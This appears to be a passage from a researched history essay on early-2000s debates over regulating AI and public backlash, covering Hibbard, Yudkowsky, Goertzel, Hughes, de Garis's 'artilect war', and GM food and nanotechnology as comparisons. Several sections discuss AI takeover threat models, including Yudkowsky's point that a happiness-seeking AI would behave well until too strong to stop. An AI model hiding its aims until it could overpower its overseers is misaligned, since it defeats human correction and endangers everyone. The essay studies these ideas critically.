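On 26 May, Hibbard set out three choices for governments: prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; allow it without regulation, which he took to be the position of the institute and of most people on SL4; or allow it and regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and politically unlikely, since AI would keep creating wealth and relieving people of work, and voters would never agree on where to stop.

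He argued that leaving AI unregulated was "politically impossible". Science fiction had already primed people to fear AI, he said, and many would be frightened when machines began to surprise them with their intelligence, "and then politicians will get excited". They would no more tolerate unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both expected frightened people to push politicians into acting, and both thought popular ideas about AI came largely from fiction. Yudkowsky counted this public pressure as one of the dangers, but Hibbard thought it was the only force strong enough to control corporations and governments.

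Hibbard seems to have thought that a movement was necessary even if regulation was bound to come, because frightened politicians would do something, but only sustained public pressure would make them enforce it against rich institutions. He was in no hurry, since he thought real machine intelligence was decades away and that regulating the experiments of 2003 would do harm.

Hibbard's favourite precedent was nuclear power, as it had been for Brown and Duguid. Earlier in the exchange he had pointed out that officials inspect nuclear designs, and that Americans had decided through democratic politics to stop building nuclear plants because they doubted the plants were safe. But in this case regulation became something close to prohibition, the outcome Hibbard thought unlikely for AI.

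By then the thread had produced a long list of objections, and Hibbard answered them. When critics said government employees were too stupid to understand AI designs, he replied that government employees had built the atomic bomb, and that designers would have to convince the regulators. Others said that nobody could know what an AI was thinking, or that regulation would hold AIs down to what human inspectors could understand. Hibbard answered that inspectors needed to check an AI's values, not its individual thoughts. Once some AIs were safe, he argued, they could design and check more intelligent ones, though this works only if the inspectors get the first ones right.

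Hibbard also addressed the objection that regulation would slow honest projects and let an outlaw win. He thought it would hinder outlaws more, because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections. The government could meanwhile fund a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or far larger, he argued, noting that the federal budget was about $2.3 trillion a year. He admitted that an outlaw might use AI to make a nanotechnological weapon, but thought regulation would add little to that risk, whereas unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe. Much of his case depends on that near-certainty, for which he gave no calculation.

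He had the most trouble with countries that refused to regulate AI, which he called "a disturbing problem." He hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing and that democracies, being richer, would develop advanced AI first. China has since become one of the two leading AI powers without becoming a democracy.

### One enforceable rule

Yudkowsky then repeated his challenge to supporters of regulation, asking Hibbard to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds if a government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter had managed this so far. On 29 May Hibbard named one, after admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

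Hibbard's rule covered any machine that learned and could do more than a set number of operations per second, which he guessed might be about 10¹⁵. He meant the threshold to be high enough to spare most ordinary software and low enough to catch anything much more intelligent than a person. (By the early 2020s a single high-end data centre chip could do about that many simple operations per second.) Weather models that did not learn would be exempt, and other harmless programs could apply for exemptions. A machine covered by the rule could start with only one goal, human happiness. A program trained by experts in human behaviour would measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to do whatever increased it.

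He looked to hardware for enforcement. Although chips are everywhere, few factories can make them, so the government could require a lock in every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The lock would detect when someone had joined many such chips to work on one problem, and shut them down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Or the government could allow only certified computing centres to buy powerful chips. Police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people and some of them will quarrel. Treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

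Under the strict version of this plan, only a government project could build powerful learning machines. A looser version would license private projects and put inspectors inside their design teams. Hibbard listed events that might defeat either version, such as a project reaching human-level intelligence on a very modest computer, or Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles.

Yudkowsky objected to the goal, replying that an AI that wanted to see happy faces could drug everyone or replace humanity with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would behave well until it was strong enough to do either, and by then nobody could stop it. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would learn that human happiness involves family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of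 replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The two were still arguing in 2008, when Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* returned to the prospect of a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because a machine may fully understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Hibbard's rule was also a good example for Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast, since Hibbard was an intelligent, well-meaning supporter of regulation who proposed to require a design that Yudkowsky considered fatal.

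The objection does not apply to the other half of the plan, however. Governments could limit large clusters, require licences, send inspectors and control chip sales without knowing what goal an AI should have. Such measures also call into question the assumption in *Creating Friendly AI* that computing power would grow whatever governments did. A rule that only kept most people from building very large learning machines would have been a stronger reply to the challenge than Hibbard's.

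### How long would the public have?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was developing a system called Novamente, thought the two sides disagreed because they had different expectations of how fast AI would advance. In a message that Hibbard quoted, he wrote that a soft takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence over years to decades, leaves time for regulation and careful peer review, but a hard takeoff, which takes hours to months, does not. He guessed that the takeoff would be "semi-hard," which he did not find very reassuring.

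Hibbard accepted this framing. If the change came too fast for the public and the government to act, he wrote, regulation would come too late to be worth worrying about. He expected a soft takeoff, because intelligent machines would run into hard technical problems and would need long experience to develop good judgement, as people do. He also thought the first intelligent machines were far off, because researchers had made no real progress on connecting words to the senses. A machine could not reason intelligently about horses, he argued, unless it linked the word to the sight, sound and smell of them. That argument now looks weak, since language models learned to reason largely from text.

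Yudkowsky said much the same about the importance of speed in his reply of 10 May. He was concerned with AIs that improve themselves so fast that they "go FOOM". If AI instead entered society gradually, with everyone's systems improving at about the same rate, he might treat the matter as "ordinary politics". He also denied that officials could tell from a design whether its morality was safe, and a slower takeoff would not by itself give them that ability. Hibbard denied ever having said that building safe AI was easy.

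Takeoff speed measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, but people can react to much less capable machines. Even a takeoff lasting one afternoon might follow twenty years of chatbots, lost jobs and alarming news, which would give a mass movement plenty of time to form. Yudkowsky's own forecast requires some such period, since the public cannot panic over AI before takeoff unless it has noticed AI by then. The more useful measure for predicting public reaction is the time between the first machines that frighten people and the point at which politics can no longer change the outcome.

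The argument about speed continued for years, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at length in late 2008. Hanson, the economist from the Extropians list, doubted that one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

### Trusting the public

Some of the opposition to Hibbard came from distrust of ordinary people. Samantha Atkins, a member of the list, wrote on 21 May that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. She called Hibbard's faith in them "touching" but said the masses did not deserve it.

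Yudkowsky criticized institutions more harshly than voters. "There is no divine right of democracy," Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May, adding that democracy did not make anyone infallible. Yudkowsky considered Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and thought people full of the "holy indignation of the voters" would lack the humility to survive the singularity.

Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. On the web page where he kept the critique, he compared the institute's attitude to that of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while despising actual people. He wrote that such movements always lead to misery when they get power.

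Hibbard's argument did not require voters to know algebra, so Atkins's complaint misses it. People who could not have designed a catalytic converter still got laws against smog, because they knew that the air was bad and whom to blame, and legislators hired engineers. Yudkowsky's objection is more serious. Smog laws could be wrong at first and improve later, but if a single mistake with AI is fatal, democracy loses its usual advantage of being able to correct itself, though the institute would be no better able to recover from its own mistake.

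Hibbard's final argument was that anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe singularity for it should also ask for its consent. People resist changes that others force on them, he wrote, and a frightened public facing a fast-growing AI might end up in a kind of "national security war over AI".

### To lie, to persuade or to go ahead anyway

In February 2004, Goertzel argued in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* that a project is more likely to succeed if more people accept it, so researchers should look for a future that is nearly as good as the ideal one but that far more people could accept. He used "transcension" for any point at which technology fundamentally changes the nature of life and mind, whether suddenly or slowly. His example of such a compromise was a transcension that made every effort to let people go on living ordinary lives on Earth if they wished.

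Goertzel thought it naive to expect people not to resist even that version. He pointed out that the US government had banned hallucinogens and required approval before anyone put a chip in their own brain. He also said it had outlawed many kinds of stem cell research, though it had restricted federal funding for the research, not banned it. He noted too that lawsuits had plagued Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them.

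Nobody could honestly promise that ordinary life would continue, because nobody could say what superintelligent machines would do. Goertzel saw three options: researchers could lie and promise it anyway, try to convince people that the rewards were worth the risks, or launch the transcension "against most peoples' will". He chose persuasion because he valued free choice, and he was optimistic about it because people had come to accept nearly every technology after some initial doubt.

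He did not say what researchers should do if persuasion failed, and stopping was not among the three options. He described a cautious alternative in which an AI guardian would hold back dangerous research and move ahead only with the agreement of the vast majority of people. But someone would have to build the guardian first, and he thought a small group might do it. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that a few people could create AGI even if most of humanity was confused or hostile, though he thought the public's agreement would make success more likely and more ethical.

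Goertzel doubted that people would ever voluntarily give up advanced technology, since most would not want to lose things they enjoyed. He thought it much more likely that radical Luddites would force the world to give it up by destroying civilisation through terrorism. This was a more extreme version of Molloy's fear, and Goertzel gave no more evidence for it in the essay than Molloy did.

### James Hughes's plea for ordinary public policy

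The institute let a critic of its attitude to politics speak at its own conference. James Hughes, a bioethicist and sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 8 September 2007. In the talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), he said his field was politics and public policy and added, "Apparently some of you hate that." He wanted people who cared about AGI to "come in from the cold" and work with the officials who already dealt with similar dangers.

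Hughes agreed that AGI was likely and dangerous, but he disliked the belief that a few programmers would make it safe and that everyone else could wait. He compared this belief to a religious hope for the end of the world. He argued that working on arms control out of fear of nuclear war is serious, but that expecting "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory to solve the world's problems is magical thinking.

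Hughes suggested that dangerous minds might need licences, as drivers do, that perhaps only governments should own the most powerful AIs, and that some technology might have to be banned. He told an audience that had come to hear about the singularity that delaying it might sometimes be better than being dead. Governments already regulated dangerous computing, since forty countries had agreed in 1996 to control exports of weapons and some civilian technology, including supercomputers and encryption software. Security experts were fighting Storm, a network of up to two million hijacked computers that attacked researchers who tried to study it, but Hughes could find very few of them thinking about future AI.

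Hughes also expected trouble over jobs, which the earlier forecasters had hardly mentioned. He cited predictions that automation would put half or more of the workforce out of work by 2030 or 2050. He doubted the faster schedule, partly because he expected people to turn against the machines first, much as the Luddites had. Better explanations would not calm people who had lost their livelihoods, but a share of the money might. To prevent a backlash, he wanted a new bargain over work and income that would give everyone a stake in what robots produced.

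### Majorities and small groups

Yudkowsky wrote about politics again in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In the draft he posted online, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted risk-reduction strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most people in a large body, such as a country's voters or a legislature's members. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and will in one place.

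He thought relinquishment was impossible because it tends to need unanimity. He classed slowing a dangerous technology as a difficult majoritarian strategy and speeding up a good one as a local strategy. He did not rule out mass movements, but he warned that history books mostly record the successful ones, and that building one takes decades, considerable luck and a public already willing to listen. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

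The right kind of strategy for AI depends on takeoff. A majoritarian strategy, which needs most people to comply but not everyone, could work if no single AI can do catastrophic damage and a majority of Friendly AIs can hold the unfriendly ones in check. Legislation might then make researchers publish their safety plans or punish them if their AIs did harm. This would not prevent every mistake, but it might be enough. If the first AI to pass some threshold can quickly overpower everything else, a law that most people obey is useless, and whoever builds that first AI has to get it right.

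This was a real change from 2001, when he had expected any regulations that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". He now conceded that ordinary laws might be adequate in a slow takeoff, which was most of what Hibbard had asked for. But he still thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely. He also argued that plans for a slow takeoff would fail disastrously in a fast one, while technical work for a fast takeoff would still be useful in a slow one, and that people could switch to the majoritarian strategy if no sharp jump came.

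The argument is sound for technical research, which is valuable whether takeoff is fast or slow, but it is less convincing for politics. Yudkowsky himself says that a movement takes decades and many people's working lives, so nobody can build one after discovering that takeoff is slow. Someone unsure about the speed would have had reason to begin both technical and political work in 2008.

The institute continued to put technical work first. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) again rejected Joy's idea of global restriction, but they no longer blamed public panic. They argued that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give any country that had it. They also listed international cooperation and ways to avoid an AI arms race among the subjects that deserved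 research.

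## Hugo de Garis's prediction of a war over AI, 1989 to 2008

Hugo de Garis made the most extreme of the early forecasts. He expected a war over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people, and thought this world war would come late in the twenty-first century and kill billions. De Garis, an Australian with a background in physics, built experimental "artificial brains" in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, so he was predicting a backlash against his own field.

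De Garis called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In his terms, Cosmists, named after the cosmos, want to build artilects, and Terrans, named after the earth, want to prevent this by any means. His third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their brains.

### How the forecast grew

In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which he wrote in May 1989 for a philosophy journal, de Garis compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the atom would lead. He expected a bitter conflict between Cosmists and "Terras", as he then called them, on "a planetary and military scale", but gave no death toll. He thought the conflict might be avoided if spaceships took the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and live with the consequences. He admitted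 that some politicians might still reject this plan, because the artilects could come back.

*Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised an interview that de Garis had given *Wired*. Moravec had suggested that AIs in space would leave the earth alone for some time, but de Garis now thought the Terrans would chase the Cosmists into space and try to destroy them. Finney noted that de Garis was still working on a brain of a million neurons and had "a ways to go before his machines take over". In 1999 a mailing-list post, *Artilects & stuff*, quoted de Garis as saying that a war "killing billions of people" was almost inevitable. The subscriber who posted it seemed to be mocking the prediction, adding "Oh yes, I couldn't agree more ;-)".

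De Garis set out the whole scenario in a book-length manuscript, *The Artilect War* (2001), and published a book under that title in 2005. His 2008 paper at the first AGI conference has the same title and cites only the book.

### Could anyone build an artilect?

De Garis begins the 2008 paper by comparing the processing speed of the brain with that of future computers. He estimated that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 10⁴ connections that carry at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. A hand-held object contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms, and if each could switch in a thousandth of a trillionth of a second, the object would process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain. An artilect the size of an asteroid would be a further trillion times faster.

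Chips in 2020 were still far from storing one bit per atom. De Garis also knew that speed alone would not produce intelligence, and he expected neuroscience to supply the missing principles over several decades. Engineers instead built machines that converse well by training them on huge amounts of text, with little help from neuroscience. His forecast of a war doesn't depend on the enormous numbers, because people would have reason to fear a machine only somewhat more capable than they are.

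In the web page *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000), Chris Malcolm called the arguments that robots would take over silly and was surprised that so many well-educated people believed them. Even if he was right, people could still go to war over artilects if many of them believed that somebody was about to build one.

### The case for each side

De Garis argued for the Cosmists with a story about bacteria. An alien visits the earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that none can evolve into many-celled life, which means there will be no plants, animals or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis thought stopping evolution at the human level would be a similar tragedy, even though people, like the bacteria, cannot imagine what would be lost. He also thought Cosmism would satisfy the religious feelings of scientists who had no religion.

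He added that artificial brains would become the world's largest industry, and that neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers. Both are reasons to expect that artilects will be built, but they don't show that building them would be good.

The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might come to see people as pests and kill them as casually as people swat mosquitoes. De Garis argued that nobody could rule this out, because of how engineers would have to build the machines. His own method, "evolutionary engineering", makes random changes to a circuit, tests the results, keeps the best and repeats. It can produce circuits too complex for anyone to design, but their builder does not know how they work. This argument still applies, because developers now mostly train neural networks by other methods but also understand the results only in part.

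The Terrans also complain that the Cosmists are gambling with the lives of billions of people who never agreed to the risk. This seems to be the best argument on either side. The bacteria story suggests that something wonderful might come after humanity, but it gives no reason to hurry. De Garis himself thought artificial brains would be useful and fairly safe for another 30 or 40 years, and he wanted humanity to discuss the matter during that time and then decide.

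De Garis himself was divided. For about ten years he presented both cases without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he wrote in the manuscript, but in public he called himself a Terran because he was trying to raise the alarm. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), a short essay for Kurzweil's website, he wrote "I'm both", but added that the extinction of humanity would be a smaller tragedy than never building artilects. He admitted that this sounded monstrous. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he dreaded going down in history as the "father of gigadeaths".

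### From household robots to war

In the manuscript, the trouble starts with popular household robots that clean, teach and keep families company. Families replace them every few years with cleverer ones, and eventually begin to wonder how clever the companies will let the robots get. Priests and local politicians take up the question, and national politicians follow once it is safe. Terran groups sabotage companies and kill some of their chiefs. Most people still tolerate the robots as long as the robots hurt nobody.

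In de Garis's scenario, an accident then leads the public to demand a limit on machine intelligence. The accidents he suggested were a household robot poisoning its owners' drinks, robot soldiers getting out of control, or a stock-market crash putting millions of people out of work. The United Nations tries to impose a limit. Countries that depend on the industry, perhaps Japan, resist for a while, but after more accidents and perhaps an embargo, every government becomes Terran.

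The Cosmists go into hiding, and a few hundred of them settle on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. There they work on artilects and on a weapon to deter attack. The Terrans find out, and the two sides threaten each other until war breaks out. De Garis offered this last part only as speculation. In the 2008 version, the Terrans instead seize a world government in a coup and begin to exterminate the Cosmists, who have expected this and fight back.

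De Garis called the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth "climbing time". If it lasted less than about five years, he thought, there would be no war between Cosmists and Terrans, because nobody would have time to organise one. He expected it to last at least ten years, probably much longer, and to begin no earlier than 2030. It has arguably begun already, since machines that hold a fluent conversation were in wide use by 2023.

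Climbing time includes the years when machines are impressive but still weaker than people, which takeoff speed leaves out. De Garis thought the public and governments would need only five to ten years to respond once people saw real intelligence in the products they owned.

### Would people divide into two camps?

De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did. He concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

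The votes are poor evidence. People who attend a lecture on artificial brains are unusually interested in them, and these voters had just heard a Cosmist describe the prospect. They could vote only yes or no, so anyone who wanted to wait fifty years, or to build something less powerful, could not say so. Raising a hand also didn't commit anyone to act. De Garis reported that most of the voters were as torn as he was, which makes it hard to believe they would go to war over the question.

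He also did not expect the even split to last. In the manuscript he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans when they have to choose, because fear is so powerful. But if nearly everyone is a Terran and every government has banned artilects, the police can deal with the Cosmists as a criminal conspiracy. His prediction of a war therefore assumes that the Cosmists include many of the richest and most brilliant people alive and can hide a weapons programme in space.

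Cyborgs complicate the division further. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, agreed with de Garis about the danger and wrote in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997) that human dominance would soon end. But Warwick came to expect that everyone would become a cyborg, which would leave no Terrans to fight a war. When readers suggested this to de Garis, he replied that millions of people would refuse. He imagined a mother adding a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. Nearly all of the child's thinking would then happen in the grain, and a Terran would say that she had killed her baby. He may be right that some people would feel this way, but a society with every degree of enhancement would not divide clearly into two sides.

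The larger problem is that he assumes people will choose sides by their view of humanity's place in the universe. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire chose sides over wages, apprenticeships and the quality of stockings. De Garis mentions lost jobs as one possible result of an accident, but otherwise he expects robots to free people from dull work. Nobody in his story joins the Terrans because a robot has replaced them. His two camps also leave out anyone who wants AI but distrusts the companies that make it.

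### Must they fight?

De Garis thought compromise was impossible because humanity either builds artilects or does not, and the Terrans would accept no risk of extinction. But most people have lived for decades with some risk of a catastrophic nuclear war, and the countries that own nuclear weapons have agreed to limit their number without abolishing them. The cap on machine intelligence in de Garis's own scenario is also a compromise, since it lets people keep the robots they already have.

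His argument for a first strike applies mainly to the Terrans, who have to act before artilects exist because people can't defeat them afterwards. This is a good reason to act early, but not necessarily to kill anyone, because a government still in control can close laboratories and arrest their staff. De Garis doubted this would work if people could build an artilect in a basement. But in that case killing the known Cosmists would not work for long either, and he expected new ones to replace them.

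The Cosmists have much less reason to attack first, because they need time and secrecy and a war would deprive them of both. In both versions of the scenario they arm themselves to deter the Terrans or to hit back. De Garis compared the result to the Cold War, which he described as a dispute over who should own capital. The comparison weakens his prediction, because the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other's systems, had thousands of nuclear weapons and never fought each other directly.

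### The death toll

De Garis got his figure of billions of deaths, which he called "gigadeath", by extending a graph of deaths in earlier wars to the late twenty-first century. He plotted the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million.

With only three points, the answer depends on the shape of the curve. If deaths grow by a constant percentage each year from 1815 to 1945 and continue at that rate until 2090, the toll is between 4 and 17 billion. The upper figure is more people than are likely to be alive then. A straight line through the 1815 and 1945 points gives 100 to 200 million.

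The choice of wars also affects how steeply the graph rises. Historians usually put the Napoleonic Wars at several million deaths. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which is missing from the graph, killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, as many as de Garis gives for the First World War. Including it would make the rise much gentler. The graph also includes no wars after 1945, although none in the more than sixty years to 2008 was anywhere near as deadly as the Second World War.

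De Garis supported the curve with a total for all political killing in the twentieth century, including purges and genocides. He put it at about 200 million in the 2001 essay and about 300 million in 2008. Neither total can be compared with the deaths in a single war.

De Garis could have argued without the graph that a world war might kill billions of people. Large nuclear arsenals could already kill that many, directly or through famine, and later weapons might be worse. But neither the weapons nor the graph makes a war over AI more likely.

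### A religious apocalypse?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, places de Garis in a movement he calls "Apocalyptic AI". In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argues that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which God will soon defeat evil and give the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In the AI version, evolution overcomes the body's limits and people live forever as software. Geraci and Robinson list four elements in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019): a sharp division between mind and body, distress at the body's failings, a glorious new world of machine intelligence, and human minds that escape death by moving into machines.

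De Garis fits much of this. He complains about our "puny 80 years", calls Cosmism a scientist's religion and imagines artilects that create universes. He also sees "a kind of cosmic inevitability" in the rise of the artilect. Even if the Terrans win the first war, he expects more wars until the Cosmists win. His only real argument for this is that each generation will produce new Cosmists.

De Garis's prediction resembles an ancient apocalypse less closely on salvation. An ancient apocalypse promises that the faithful will be saved, but the machines the Cosmists build may kill them, and only the Cyborgs can hope for new bodies. Another difference is that the Terrans aren't evil. De Garis gives them good arguments and counts himself partly as one of them.

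Geraci studies how religious ideas shape public discussion of robots, so he does not assess whether the predictions are accurate. His reading may explain why de Garis was so sure of the ending, but it does not show that the earlier steps are wrong.

### What should happen first

Nobody can yet check de Garis's forecast of a war in the 2080s, but he also predicted what would come before it. In February 2001 he bet that the artilect debate would be "on everyone's mind" within a few years. That had not happened by 2008, when he was still complaining that the debate was largely confined to technologists and that philosophers hardly knew about it.

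He tied his other predictions to AI's progress instead of to dates. As AI approached human ability, he expected it to become the leading issue in world politics, ahead of the economy and ordinary rivalry between states. He expected political parties to form around whether humanity ought to remain the dominant species. He also expected opponents to burn factories and assassinate the heads of AI companies, starting before most of the public had turned against the machines.

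Violence is the weakest of these tests. The Unabomber maimed a computer scientist in 1993, when there were no artilects and no Terran movement, and a few angry people are enough to carry out attacks like those of recent years on AI companies or their staff. Political parties divided over human survival would be much stronger evidence for de Garis, especially if one side openly said that building artilects was worth human extinction, a view he expected millions of people to hold.

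## Genetically modified food and nanotechnology as test cases, 1998 to 2009

In the early 2000s, forecasters had to guess how the public would react to AI, which few people knew much about, but two other technologies could give them some evidence. Europeans had recently turned against genetically modified (GM) food, a backlash that Brown and Duguid had cited in their reply to Joy. Scientists and officials then expected a backlash against nanotechnology too and spent several years preparing for it, but little opposition developed.

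### Europe rejects modified food

A GM crop carries genes that scientists have inserted, in the 1990s usually to help it survive a weedkiller or make its own insecticide. The first big shipments of American GM soya reached Europe in late 1996, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. That March, after years of reassurance, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". GM crops had nothing to do with BSE, but many Europeans no longer believed officials who told them that food was safe. *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, in Wilson Quarterly, describes the work of Moore, a policy scholar who traces much of the resistance to a loss of confidence in science that grew out of such unrelated events.

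British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a purée of GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well for about two years. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, later judged the study flawed, but by early 1999 newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein foods". Iceland, a frozen-food chain, had already dropped GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and most of the large British supermarkets announced in 1999 that they would do the same.

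The European Union (EU) stopped approving new genetically modified products in 1998, and the next year several governments said openly they would block approvals until the rules were stricter. When the EU proposed rules that would have ended the freeze, five of its 15 members opposed them, according to Wilson Quarterly. The freeze lasted until 2004.

Gaskell (2000), *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, used the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, to show that Europeans still supported medical uses of genetic engineering while opposition to GM food was growing. *European Responses to Biotechnology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that two-thirds of respondents said they would not buy GM fruit even if it tasted better. It suggests that one reason for the opposition was that the first major products had helped seed companies, chemical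 companies and farmers but offered shoppers nothing. The success of the cheap tomato purée fits this explanation. It is also a reason to be careful with the two-thirds figure, because people may buy things they tell an interviewer they would refuse.

### Why Americans went on eating it

By about 2000, over half of the US soybean crop, a quarter of the corn and over 70 per cent of the cotton came from GM seed, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. The worldwide area of GM crops had grown from 4 million acres in 1996 to more than 100 million.

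The political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel saw "little evidence of a broad consumer backlash" among Americans by the end of 1999, when by their account biotechnology was already used in about 60 per cent of the food in American shops. Just Food, a trade news service, summarised their reasons for the difference between American and European reactions. Americans had not experienced anything like the BSE scandal. The EU's biotechnology industry employed about 39,000 people, against 153,000 in the United States, and the main companies behind GM food were American or Swiss, so European politicians who attacked GM food upset few employers at home. A related paper, *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, adds that Europe had recently changed how it regulated many kinds of risk.

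American sales are weak evidence of approval, though. US law did not require GM food to be labelled, so people who disliked it had no easy way to avoid it. Europeans could protest by not buying GM products, and a few supermarket purchasing managers could then withdraw them from sale for everyone. Opponents of most other technologies have no such easy way to act.

According to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018), the companies thought of their work as humanitarian and good for the environment, and popular opposition largely surprised them. Their reputation for secrecy and aggression made the opposition worse, but it can't explain much of the difference between the continents, since the same companies were selling on both.

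### The "grey goo" scare

Nanotechnology deals with structures up to about 100 nanometres across. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. In the early 2000s most of it was a kind of chemistry that produced better coatings, sunscreens and computer chips. People also used the word for molecular manufacturing, the idea that tiny machines could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The grey goo in Joy's essay was a mass of such machines copying themselves out of control.

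In November 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, in which a swarm of nanoparticles escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* cited a report that a film was already finished. In *Why nano fear will not disappear*, Rejeski calculated that 20 million people could easily see a film of the book, whereas Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which turned Americans against pesticides, had at first reached a few hundred thousand readers at best.

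ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, then published *The Big Down* (2003), an 80-page report. The group had helped keep GM products out of Europe and Africa, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003), so people in the industry took notice. ETC Group wanted all research on molecular manufacturing to stop and companies to suspend commercial production of new nanomaterials until safety rules existed. It also proposed an international forum to evaluate new technologies, and monitoring of corporations under the United Nations. Feder (2003), in *From Nanotechnology's Sidelines, One More Warning*, compared the group to a software company that adds features with each release. Within a day, a subscriber had forwarded Feder's story to the Extropians mailing list.

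Some experts dismissed the report, but others were more careful. In the Taipei Times (2003), Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute said of the ETC Group's director, "Making fun of Pat Mooney is not the way to go here." Kevin Ausman, who helped to run a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, credited the ETC Group with being the first nonscientific group to raise the issue of nanomaterials' toxicity, but he was dismayed that it also warned of "green goo", its name for engineered organisms out of control, which he considered science fiction.

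At the end of April, news that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology put grey goo on the front pages. He had been a prominent critic of GM crops, and ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) describes how the headlines revived memories of the fight over modified food. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* pointed out that only four of the 80 pages in the group's report *The Big Down* dealt with molecular manufacturing. The rest covered topics such as the safety of tiny particles, jobs and the danger of monopoly. The prince had ordered several copies of the report but had not spoken to the group.

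### The 2004 inquiry and the first surveys

The British government wanted to avoid another GM dispute, so in June 2003 it commissioned the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The academies published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, in July 2004. They found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and noted that none of the industrial representatives they spoke to had raised the idea. They rejected a moratorium.

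The academies took the less dramatic danger of toxicity seriously. Some particles are more toxic when they are very small, because they have more surface for their weight, and they probably enter cells more easily. The academies advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and wanted a ban on releasing free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until researchers had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. They also wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles of a known chemical as a new chemical, and manufacturers to name them in ingredient lists. Their position on toxicity was closer to the ETC Group's than newspaper coverage of grey goo suggested.

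The academies also commissioned a survey of the British public. Only 29 per cent of people had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 per cent could offer any definition. Of those who could, 68 per cent (about 13 per cent of the whole sample) thought it would make life better, and 4 per cent thought it would make life worse. In two workshops, members of the public liked the medical possibilities but asked who would control the technology, and compared it with GM crops and nuclear power. The academies called for an immediate public debate, before people had taken fixed positions.

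American opinion looked much the same. Cobb and Macoubrie's *Public perceptions about nanotechnology* (2004) analysed a nationally representative telephone survey of adults, 1,536 of them according to Multimedia Research's *Nanotechnology and the Public*. Most knew little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 40 per cent expected more benefits than risks, 22 per cent expected more risks, and the rest expected the two to balance. People were more hopeful than worried. Of the possible risks, they most wanted to avoid losing privacy to tiny surveillance devices, and they did not trust business leaders to protect their health.

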